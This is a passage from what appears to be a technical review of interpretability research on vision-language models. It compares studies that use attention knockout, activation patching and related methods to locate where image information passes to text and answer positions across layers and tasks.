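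Llama-3.2-Vision, the model with cross-attention layers, shows a much larger gap. When Palacios and colleagues switched off all cross-attention layers outside layers 10 to 65 in the 90-billion-parameter version, it reached 103.5% of its normal performance. When they kept only the cross-attention layers outside that range, performance fell to 39.5%. The cross-attention layers are the model's only access to the image, so other layers cannot make up for their loss.

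Palacios and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the vector at the last position to find when the answers to multiple-choice questions become available there. Its accuracy levelled off at about the full model's accuracy around layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in InternVL2-8B and layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. In each model this is several layers after the point where blocking the image does the most damage, as one would expect if the information takes time to reach the last position. However, a classifier can find information that the model never uses, so this result shows only roughly when the answer information arrives.

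### Does the answer position read the image itself?

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the last step. They studied how LLaVA-1.5 names objects, starting with which image tokens hold the necessary information.

They selected 4,318 photographs, each with a small object that the model named correctly but could no longer name when noise covered it. They then replaced some image tokens at the input with an average image token computed from 50,000 other pictures. This removes what is specific to those tokens while keeping their size normal. They tested the model by asking for a description, by asking whether the object was present, and by asking 100 hand-written questions, such as "What is on the bed?", on a separate set of images. The table gives the share of correct answers that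 became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Over the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Most influential by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Chosen at random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Background tokens with very large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

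The information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens over it and their immediate neighbours. Including the neighbours more than doubled the damage, which fits with CLIP's mixing of information between nearby patches. The background tokens with large vectors hardly mattered for naming a specific object. (The caption above these results states that lower percentages mean more damage, but the method description and the conclusions in the text require the opposite.)

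Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image tokens. Although LLaVA was not trained to predict words at these positions, many of their vectors in late layers decode to suitable words. Tokens over a patterned sweater, for example, decoded to fragments of "sweater" and "diamond". In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the tokens over an object decoded to its name in the best layer. That layer was on average 25.7 of 33, counting the input. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the averages were 6.5% and layer 25.1 of 29.

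This peak comes late, at 78% of the depth in LLaVA-1.5 and 87% in Qwen2-VL-2B. According to the knockout results, text positions take in most of the useful image information much earlier. They must therefore be able to use image tokens before those tokens resemble word vectors, so the logit lens is a poor guide to when the transfer happens.

The third experiment used attention knockout on the 100 open questions. Neo and colleagues started the model's reply with "It is a" and looked at the next word. They blocked the last position from attending either to the object tokens and their neighbours or to all the other image tokens, about ten layers at a time. The table shows the share of performance that remained.

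| Image tokens blocked | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and neighbours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All others | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The last position reads the object tokens directly, mostly in the middle and later layers. Blocking this in all layers reduced performance by only a third, so the object's name must often have reached the last position by another route, such as through the question tokens. Neo and colleagues did not block the question tokens from reading the image, so they could not measure how much that route contributes. With only 100 questions, a difference of 0.07 between two layer ranges corresponds to about seven answers, so it is uncertain exactly which range has the lowest value.

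The surroundings mattered most in layers 1 to 10, as they did for the question tokens in Zhang and colleagues' study. Here too the surroundings make up most of the image, so amplification may account for some of the loss.

Neo and colleagues also tested a proposal by Basu and colleagues that the model first gathers image information in the last row of image tokens. They blocked that row from attending to the rest of the image in each layer range, and performance did not change. The model therefore does not need this step, at least for naming objects.

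### Descriptions and longer answers

The experiments so far examined one predicted word, but a description requires many, and each word the model generates adds a position that can attend to the image. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) asked two models to describe 80 photographs. Their main model was InternVL2-76B, whose language model has 80 layers, and they repeated the work on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

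In InternVL2-76B, the request's tokens made up less than 5% of the input but received over 60% of the attention from the generated words. To test whether those tokens contained image information, Kaduri and colleagues ran three knockouts, which stopped the generated words, the request, or both from attending to the image in all layers.

They scored each result by comparing it with the model's normal description. GPT-4 listed the physical objects in both texts and matched the lists, which gave an F1 score (a combined measure of how many objects the new description kept and how few it added). Human raters agreed with GPT-4's judgements about 96% of the time. Even so, descriptions from an almost undisturbed model scored only about 0.8, because GPT-4 does not list objects exactly the same way each time.

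When the generated words could not attend to the image, the F1 score was 0.4, about half of this practical maximum. The descriptions were coherent but left out some details and got others wrong. They still mentioned a black cat in a white sink but not the tap or the toothpaste, and they described a man's white military cap as black. The text positions of the request therefore contain a rough summary of the image, even though the request, "describe the image", doesn't specify what to look for.

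When the request could not attend to the image, the model scored 0. It typically apologised and replied that it could not see or describe images, although every word it generated after the first had full access to the image tokens. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request's tokens serve as an essential global description of the image.

At least part of this result has a simpler explanation. Kaduri and colleagues divide the sequence into image, request and generated tokens, so the request includes the last input position, from which the model predicts its first word. When the image is blocked from the whole request, the model predicts that word without image information, and a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" is likely to continue as an apology. Blocking the image from every request token except the last would show how much of the failure comes from the missing summary.

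Kaduri and colleagues' results on layers do not depend on this point. They blocked access to the image from a given layer onwards and varied the starting layer. Starting after layer 40 of 80 made hardly any difference, while scores rose steeply as the starting layer moved from 20 to 40. They then allowed access only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the network. Scores were between 0.75 and 0.81, about as good as normal, even when no text position could access the image in any other layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, half of the network.

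This agrees with the skipping experiments, which also indicate that the first quarter of InternVL2-76B is not needed for reading the image. The model's attention pattern alone would have suggested the opposite, because attention to the image was high in layers 0 to 5, dropped sharply, and rose only moderately in layers 20 to 40. If LLaVA-1.5-13B has a similar pattern, amplification may explain part of its large early drop.

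The generated words also take in details directly from the image in the middle layers. Kaduri and colleagues identified 231 objects that disappeared from the model's descriptions when the generated words had no access to the image. They checked where attention peaked in normal runs as the model wrote about each object. In the middle layers, the peak was on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases. The peaks alone do not prove that the model used this information, but restoring access to the image in those layers brought the missing details back.

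The summary in the request is quite coarse. Kaduri and colleagues ran a model with the request "describe the image", kept only the request's tokens, and then asked yes/no questions from MME. Average accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% when the model had the whole image. On questions about colour and number it was 47%, no better than guessing. Adding the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81%.

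Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) studied when a model needs the image during its reply, in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*. They gave models a picture of a fruit and an unrelated maths puzzle, and asked them to reply "The fruit in the image is …" and then answer the puzzle. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at its answer. Both patterns reversed when the model had to solve the puzzle first.

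Gupta and colleagues then blocked the image in all layers while the model was generating the fruit's name. One version blocked it only from the position currently producing a word. The other, which they call total blocking, also blocked it from all the text positions between the image and the current one, so no text could pass the information on. The table gives the percentage of fruits named correctly.

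| Model | No blocking | Current position only | All text positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |

In the two 7B models, both pathways contribute. Blocking the current position lowered accuracy by 19 to 32 points, and blocking the other text positions as well lowered it by another 18. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, also blocking the other text positions made no difference. In the smallest model, accuracy was higher with all text positions blocked than with only the current one blocked, apparently because blocking only the current position led to more refusals and more replies with words from the puzzle, such as "the fruit in the image is money".

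Accuracy under total blocking stayed above zero partly because the models guessed common fruits such as apples and bananas. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves a few words later, once the image was available again. Blocking the image during the introductory words "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy in any of the models. These experiments block the image at all layers at once, so they show at which word the model needs the image but not at which layer.

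### Can information measures locate the transfer?

Knockouts measure damage. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure the information itself at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six GQA question types as Zhang and colleagues. At every layer, they averaged the vectors of all image tokens into one vector, X_V, and those of all question tokens into another, X_L. They then divided the information that these two contain about a target Y, the correct answer, into four parts:

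I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

R is redundant information, present in both vectors. U_V is present only in the image vector and U_L only in the question vector. S, called synergy, is available only from the two together. Calculating these parts for vectors with thousands of dimensions is not feasible, so Wu and colleagues compressed the vectors, transformed them to be approximately normally distributed and used a formula for normal distributions.

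In LLaVA-1.5-7B, U_V was highest at layers 0 and 1 and then declined. U_L dipped around layer 13, rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total at the final layer. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed nearly the same pattern. Synergy remained small, but its final-layer average of 1.28 out of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, is higher than the "below 2%" stated in the paper's abstract. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into its language representation and then reasons there.

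To test this, they blocked the question tokens from the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that U_V would rise because visual information would be "trapped" in the image tokens, and that S and the total would rise as the model compensated. All three rose for two of the six question types. On questions about spatial relations, for example, U_V rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, S from 0.85 to 1.07 and the total from 23.20 to 25.20. The total fell slightly for three of the other types, and U_V stayed at zero for the remaining one.

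When the knockout kept the question tokens from reading the image in every layer, U_L on the relation questions rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. A high U_L is therefore not evidence that the question tokens have taken in image information.

The rise in U_V is also hard to explain as trapped information. The image tokens come before the question, so this knockout cannot change their vectors. The information those vectors contain about a fixed answer, R + U_V, should therefore stay the same, but it rose from 0.87 to 1.00 bits. Either the estimate is imprecise or the target changed. The appendix defines the target as the model's own score for the correct answer, which a knockout can alter. Wu and colleagues advise caution with the absolute values and note that knockouts at specific layers would give better evidence. For now, their curves show roughly how the averaged vectors change with depth,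 and the knockout studies are better evidence of when text positions take in image information.

### Comparing the layers

The table gives each layer as a percentage of the language model's depth, where 0% is the input and 100% is the last layer. This makes models of different depths easier to compare.

| Study | Model (layers) | What happens there | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Question tokens read the surroundings | 0–4 | 0–10% |
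| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | Question tokens read the object | about 10 | 25% |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Skipping the image does most damage | about 8 | 25% |
| Palacios and colleagues | InternVL2-8B (32) | Skipping the image does most damage | about 12 | 38% |
| Palacios and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (36) | Skipping the image does most damage | about 16 | 44% |
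| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B (80) | Access to the image here is enough | 20–40 | 25–50% |
| Kaduri and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Most image information reaches the text | 4–20 | 13–63% |
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Last position reads the object | 15–24 | 47–75% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | U_L starts to rise steeply | about 19 | 59% |

The studies agree best on the layers between about 25% and 50% of the language model's depth. Using activation patching, Wang and colleagues placed the combination of image and text in layers 6 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B (19 to 47%), mostly within this range. In the newer InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, the most sensitive layers come later than in LLaVA-1.5. The cause is unknown because these models differ from LLaVA-1.5 in their encoders, training data and language models.

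Studies conflict mainly over how much the answer position reads directly from the image. Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct reading in LLaVA-1.5, while Neo and colleagues found that a third of the performance depended on it in a model of the same family. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types include the correct answer as one of two options. In two of these types, the correct option's tokens took in much more image information near layer 10 than the wrong option's. Blocking the answer position from reading the correct option lowered the answer's probability, while blocking it from reading the wrong option raised that probability. The model can apparently mark the correct option in the question and copy it later.

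The question "What is on the bed?" contains no such option to mark. Neither do the location questions, the only type for which Zhang and colleagues saw any direct reading. But the questions about what two objects have in common also lack options and showed no clear direct reading, so the lack of options cannot be the whole explanation.

Timing may also matter. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the answers to multiple-choice questions were already available at the last position by about layer 14, before the range in which Neo and colleagues found the most direct reading, so blocking that later reading would do little harm on such questions. The answer position may also read the image in normal runs even where blocking that reading has no effect. Salazar and colleagues tested this possibility with activation patching.

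## Is the answer read from the image tokens or from the question tokens?

Where a model reads the answer from depends mainly on the task. Salazar and colleagues found that the models they tested usually name an object by reading the image tokens, but work out the relative positions of two objects by reading the question tokens. The question tokens often contain the answer even when the model does not normally use them. A model can therefore lose access to one source and still answer correctly, which explains much of the disagreement between knockout studies.

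### Making the two sources disagree

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, and Salazar and colleagues repeated the main ones on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They set three tasks:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- Relations: "Where is the star in relation to the circle?"
- Localization: "Where is the star in the image?"

Each task had 400 drawings and a set of photographs. The drawings show a coloured shape at the top, bottom, left or right of a white background. Those for relations also have a second shape in the centre. The photographs came from existing datasets, with 146 examples for recognition, 1,846 for relations and 3,407 for localization. Qwen3-VL-4B answered every question about the drawings correctly. On the photographs it scored 98% for recognition, 85% for relations and 56% for localization. With a black image in place of the real one, it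 never scored above 27%.

The first experiment patches all the question tokens in every layer, so that they conflict with the image tokens. For example, the model runs on a drawing of a star while its question tokens come from a run on a drawing of a circle. The table shows whether the answer matched the image tokens or the question tokens.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Followed the question tokens | Followed the image tokens |
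|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3% | 97% |
| Relations | Drawings | 200 | 98% | 2% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91% | 9% |
| Localization | Drawings | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Localization | Photographs | 1,770 | 90% | 10% |

Patching one layer at a time gave different results for recognition and relations. For recognition, replacing the image tokens changed the answer even deep in the network, while replacing the question tokens had no effect at any layer. The object's identity therefore stays in the image tokens until the answer position reads it in a later layer. For relations, replacing the image tokens worked only up to the middle layers. After that, the question tokens determined the answer, and later still the answer position did. This order matches the text-mediated pathway.

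Localization follows the direct pathway for drawings and the text-mediated pathway for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the right one, while a drawing has a single shape on a white background. But the two sets also differ in other ways. The photograph pairs are mirror images and test only "left" and "right", while the drawings also test "top" and "bottom".

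The larger Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B models relied on the same source for each task as the 4B model, although the 8B model followed the question tokens less consistently for relations in drawings (79.5%). InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed in that it used the question tokens for localization in the drawings too. Its result for relations in drawings is weak evidence, because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without the image.

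### Listing the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can change the pathway. In the experiments above, the prompt asked for a one-word answer without listing any options. Salazar and colleagues also tried prompts that listed the permitted answers, such as the names of four shapes.

With the open prompt, replacing the question tokens never changed Qwen3-VL-4B's answer about a shape, but with the list, replacing them in the middle layers often did. The model answered every question about the drawings correctly with both prompts, so the difference did not come from one prompt being harder. The same difference appeared with photographs.

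Like Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that a model can mark the correct option in the question and copy it later. But listing the options does not always have this effect. For localization in drawings, Qwen3-VL-4B kept using the image tokens even when the prompt listed all four positions.

Rewording the question without adding options did not change the dominant pathway in any task. For relations in drawings, 86.5% to 98% of answers followed the question tokens across four wordings.

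### Blocking the normal pathway

The patching results suggest that a model should fail at recognition if its answer position cannot read the image. Salazar and colleagues tested this by blocking one step at a time in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column comes from a different experiment, which gave the model a noise image but took the question tokens from a run on the real image.

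| Task | Pictures | Answer position cannot read image | Question tokens cannot read image | Answer position cannot read question | Correct with noise image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 82% |
| Relations | Drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 95% |
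| Localization | Drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localization | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 96% |

Recognition is the clearest case of a model using a pathway it does not need. Patching indicates that the answer position reads the object's identity from the image tokens, yet blocking that step did not reduce accuracy. The noise-image experiment suggests that this is because the question tokens also contain the object's identity, although the image tokens have more influence when the two conflict.

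Salazar and colleagues describe this as rerouting through the text-mediated pathway. Blocking the direct pathway doesn't change the question tokens' vectors, because the causal mask prevents these tokens from attending to the later answer position. Any copy of the answer in those vectors was therefore already there. The block changes only the answer position, where attention weights on the remaining positions grow. Its queries in later layers also change, because its own vector now lacks the image information.

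The averages in the table hide some variation between datasets. In one set of computer-generated scenes with two objects, blocking the direct pathway lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 9.6 points. In one set of localization photographs, it raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 6.8 points and InternVL3.5-4B's by 13.6 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the direct pathway sometimes adds a noisy signal that competes with a better one in the question tokens.

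Compensation also seems to work in the other direction. For relations in drawings, 98% of answers followed the question tokens, but blocking those tokens from the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points, to 89.5%. This is far above the 25% that the model reached without an image, so another route must have supplied the relation. Compensation was weaker in photographs. There, access to the image raised accuracy by 58.7 points, from 26.4% to 85.1%, and blocking the question tokens from the image removed 34.9 of those points, or about 59%.

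### Backup components in text-only models

Researchers had seen similar compensation in text-only models. A well-studied case is how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to". A few attention heads, known as name movers, copy "Anna" to the last position. When researchers remove these heads, others known as backup name movers take over part of the copying. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described such compensation between layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023).

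Removing one component at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks all of GPT-2 small's 144 heads except the three main name movers. Eight of the 141 ranked heads are known backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone put a random backup above a random non-backup only 60% of the time, and chance is 50%. The figure rose to 94% when the ranking used how much each head's effect grew after the main name movers were removed.

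It may seem that a backup starts working only after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the capacity is already present. They identified one or two neurons that carry much of a text-only model's judgement on whether a statement is true, and varied the strength of that signal in small steps. For many later components, the contribution to the judgement followed a straight line:

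contribution = own + γ · λ

λ is the strength of the main signal, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with own = 0.5 and γ = −2 contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 in a normal run, so it works against the correct judgement. When the main signal is gone, it contributes 0.5, which looks like a repair even though the component follows the same rule throughout. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump.

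Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 components across four models, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They chose the components for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for models in general. In the vision-language case, the backup also exists before the knockout, but it is a second copy of the answer in the question tokens and does not counteract the first.

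In text-only models, compensation is usually partial and performance falls. Salazar and colleagues consider their result a stronger form of compensation because accuracy hardly changed. Part of this difference may come from how they measured accuracy. For open prompts, they compared only the permitted answers (four in each set of drawings and 22 object names in the recognition photographs), which can hide a large loss of confidence.

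### What follows for knockout studies

Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the direct pathway in LLaVA models had almost no effect. Blocking it in Qwen3-VL-4B also has almost no effect on recognition, even though patching indicates that the model reads the answer directly from the image tokens in that task. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore shows that the LLaVA models can answer the tested questions without the direct pathway, but not whether they normally use it.

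A large drop can also be hard to interpret. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the question tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B from reading the image, shape recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. This suggests that the shape's identity passes through the question tokens. But patching showed no sign of text mediation for recognition in either LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen3-VL-4B.

Both results could be correct if the answer position reads the shape from the image tokens but relies on the question tokens to locate it. The two drawings in a pair differ in the shape but not in its position, so swapping question tokens between them would change nothing. Blocking the question tokens from the image would remove the location, and the direct reading from the image tokens would fail. Alternatively, question tokens without access to the image may make the model behave as if there were no image,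 as in the apologies that Kaduri and colleagues observed. Qwen3-VL-4B did no worse when its question tokens were blocked from the image, so it does not need them to locate a single shape.

### One answer can use both pathways

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of division in Qwen3-VL-8B. The images are strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and the question asks for the letter inside a named shape. The researchers copied vectors between runs that differed in both the image and the question, and chose the pairs so that a copied location would lead to a different answer than a copied letter. This avoids the problem with matched pairs.

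Replacing the vector at the answer position with the one from another run had almost no effect up to layer 20 of 36. In layers 23 to 29, the replacement made the model give the letter in its own picture at the location the other run had asked about, so the vector carried a location in those layers. From layer 30 onwards, the model gave the other run's letter.

The position of the question word for the shape, such as "star", first picked up the location of the matching panel from the image. The answer position then took the location from that word's position and used it to read the letter directly from the image tokens.

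Gandikota and colleagues also blocked both of the letter's routes at once, whereas Salazar and colleagues blocked only one step at a time. When the 32 heads that normally read the letter at the answer position lost access to the image, 88.2% of answers survived. The positions between the shape word and the answer position had also read the letter and supplied a copy. When they blocked this second route as well, only 2.6% of answers survived. This is direct evidence of a fallback, although it comes from one narrow task.

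It is uncertain whether LLaVA-1.5 works the same way. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports that model families with a frozen vision encoder have no comparable set of heads that read the image region being described. LLaVA-1.5's encoder was frozen during training, which may be one reason the model depends more on its question tokens.

### Markers, longer answers and whole groups of tokens

Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched the markers between speakers' turns. Several of these come after the question, so they can pass information from both the image and the question to the answer position.

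Relations in photographs seem to depend on the question tokens. In the second step of the text-mediated pathway, the answer position reads those tokens, yet blocking this step lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 1.5 points. The markers may have carried the information instead, or the model may have used the direct pathway; Salazar and colleagues leave this open. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same knockout lowered accuracy by 47.2 points on localization in drawings and by 38.2 points on relations in one set of computer-generated scenes, so that model had no equally good alternative.

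The markers also make the recognition result ambiguous, because when the answer position cannot read the image, the object's identity could come from either the question tokens or the markers. The noise-image experiment shows that the question tokens can supply it, but not that they do so during the knockout. In Gandikota and colleagues' experiment, the positions that supplied a second copy of the letter lie in this same stretch of the input. Blocking the question tokens and the markers separately would show which the model relies on.

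Another limit is that every answer is a single word. To test slightly longer replies, Salazar and colleagues started the model's answer with words such as "The star is located at the" and patched those words along with the question. The dominant pathway stayed the same in every task, but the decisive information was still one word. Kaduri and colleagues found that full descriptions lost many objects when the generated words could not read the image. The question tokens may therefore be a good backup for the image tokens when the answer is one simple fact, but not when it describes a detailed scene.

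Salazar and colleagues replaced all the question tokens at once. Their result shows that these tokens, as a group, carry the relation between two objects, but it doesn't show which words carry it or in what form.

### Locations attached to words

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about photographs and their mirror images, then swapped vectors between the two runs at one layer. Swapping the image tokens changed the answer only in early layers, and swapping all the text tokens changed it mainly in later ones. Swapping only the words for the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers.

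To find out how these words encode location, Kang and colleagues placed objects in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid in synthetic images. For every object, they averaged the vector of its word over all 16 cells and subtracted this average from the vector for each cell. The subtraction removes most of what is specific to the word and leaves what changes with location. Averaging the remainders over many objects gave one vector for each cell, which they call a spatial ID:

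spatial ID(cell) = average over objects of [ word vector(cell) − mean word vector over all cells ]

If a spatial ID represents location, adding it to the word "dog" should change where the model places the dog. Kang and colleagues tested this in 11 models by adding the ID for one side and subtracting the ID for the other. They scaled the vectors to five times the length of the word's own vector. In the median model, this reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%, so the intervention is disruptive even without meaningful content.

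The object words matter most, but nearby words seem to receive some of the same location information. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding spatial IDs to the object words reversed 81% of answers, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, the figures were 46% and 26%.

In runs without any intervention, when LLaVA-1.5-7B or Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave a wrong answer, the locations encoded in the object words were often wrong too. In LLaVA, inserting the correct spatial IDs at layer 1 raised accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4 points. This suggests that the later layers often correctly use the locations they receive, and that the error arises earlier.

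These results agree with the text-mediated pathway that Salazar and colleagues found for relations. The questions also name both possible answers, which may strengthen the effect. In a separate test, the two pictures had objects in the same places but in different colours. Swapping the colour words in the question at the middle layers changed the answer. The model therefore used the text to answer a question about colour, as Qwen3-VL-4B did for shapes when the prompt listed the options.

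*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found more direct reading from the image tokens with a different kind of question, which asked for the colour of an object beside another one. Salazar and colleagues count this as recognition because the model has to report an attribute, not a relation.

### When text tokens have no effect

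*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict text mediation altogether. The researchers used photographs of familiar objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They ran nine models on the altered picture and, at one layer, inserted vectors from a run on the normal picture. They then counted how often the answer changed from the altered colour to the usual one.

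Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60 to 84% of the answers, and replacing only those of the image tokens had nearly the same effect in most models. Replacing only the text tokens changed 0 to 2% of the answers, and replacing only the last token changed 0 to 1%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that text tokens have no causal effect on the choice of colour.

The task explains most of this result. "What color is the banana?" asks for one visible attribute and lists no options, so it resembles open recognition, where Salazar and colleagues also found that replacing the question tokens had no effect. The result provides little evidence about relations. It also doesn't show that the text tokens lack the colour, since the unpatched image tokens still supplied the conflicting colour.

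Qwen2-VL-7B does show signs of a second copy of the image information. Replacing every position changed 82 of 100 answers, replacing the image tokens changed 57, and replacing the text tokens changed none. So 25 answers changed only when every position was replaced. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to visual information that has moved into text positions. In the 72-billion-parameter version, replacing the image tokens had the same effect as replacing every position.

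The result of patching the last token depends heavily on the layer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched around the layer where the logit lens first ranks the visible colour above the usual one, on average 36 to 71% of the way through the network. In later layers, the last token can still attend to the image and recover the original colour. Their conclusion that patching the last token does not work for vision-language models is too general, because patching it after the final layer always produces the other run's answer.

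Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, obtained large effects by patching the last token, using pictures from the same dataset. They kept the image fixed and changed the question from the object's colour in the picture to its usual colour. In five models, most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the model. Their patches test which source the question calls for, not which colour is in the picture, so the layers for the two need not match exactly. The results show that patching the last token can work if the layer is late enough.

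### From a detail in the picture to a safety verdict

Some questions require the model to combine a visual detail with a proposed action. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether an image and a prompt were safe together. They paired one prompt, "Can I swim here now?", with two pictures that called for opposite answers. They replaced vectors at three places: the image tokens over the edited area, the most relevant word in the prompt, and the last position.

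The edited area had a large effect in early layers, as did the last position in later ones. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues define the "handoff" layer as the first where replacing the last position closes more than half of the gap between the unsafe and the safe run. The table shows this layer for image changes and for one-word prompt changes, with layers numbered from zero.

| Model | Layers | Handoff, image changed | Handoff, prompt changed |
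|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 26 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the effect of replacing the last position rises abruptly, from closing 9% of the gap at layer 43 to 51% at layer 44. The layers are nearly the same for both kinds of change, which suggests that this is where a verdict reaches the answer position, whatever the source of the evidence. A linear readout at that point also predicted the model's verdicts well, including its mistakes.

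Replacing the most relevant word had little effect when the image changed, but the timing suggests that the information still passed through an intermediate step rather than being read directly from the edited area. The effect of the edited area fell almost to zero before the last position began to have a strong effect. In some layers in between, the deciding information must therefore have been mainly elsewhere, possibly in other image tokens, in markers, or spread over many words of the prompt and the instructions.

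Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues note that because they tested one place at a time, they cannot rule out information spread over several positions. Their image results also rest on only 15 to 25 pairs per model, and 46 of the 60 image pairs in the full dataset differ slightly outside the intended area. Replacing all the prompt tokens together, as Salazar and colleagues did, would test whether safety verdicts use the text-mediated pathway.

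### Differences that the task does not explain

Question type and the presence of listed options explain most of the disagreement about which tokens carry the answer. They do not explain why knocking out the direct pathway affected object naming so differently in two models. Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a third of its performance when the last position could not attend to the image tokens for the object and its surroundings. Qwen3-VL-4B lost no performance when its direct pathway was knocked out, on photographs and questions taken from the same work.

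The studies differ in both model and scoring. Salazar and colleagues took the highest-ranked of 22 object names as the answer, even if the model would have produced a different word. They report knockouts in LLaVA-1.5-7B for shapes, where the loss was only 0.5 points, but not for Neo and colleagues' photographs. Running LLaVA-1.5-7B knockouts on those photographs with both scoring methods would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scoring.

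LLaVA-1.5-7B's heavy dependence on its question tokens also remains unexplained. The model differs from Qwen3-VL-4B in its frozen encoder, its language model, its training data and the number of points at which the image enters. Comparing the two finished models cannot show which of these differences contribute to the dependence.

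## Which image tokens and attention heads carry the information?

A vision-language model can name the main object in a photograph using only a fraction of its image tokens and attention heads, but identifying which ones is difficult. Attention weights are an unreliable guide, and testing one component at a time can mislead because several components may carry the same information. Both problems affect causal graphs of a model, which are diagrams whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose edges show which parts influence which. A readable graph of LLaVA-1.5-7B has to group some of its 576 image tokens and 1,024 attention heads and leave others out.

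### The last tokens of the image

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied factual questions such as "Which city is this building located in?" They looked at the word that refers to the picture, here "building", and calculated how much each image token adds to that word's position in a given layer:

contribution(i, j) = sum over heads of [ weight(i, j) · value(j) · W ]

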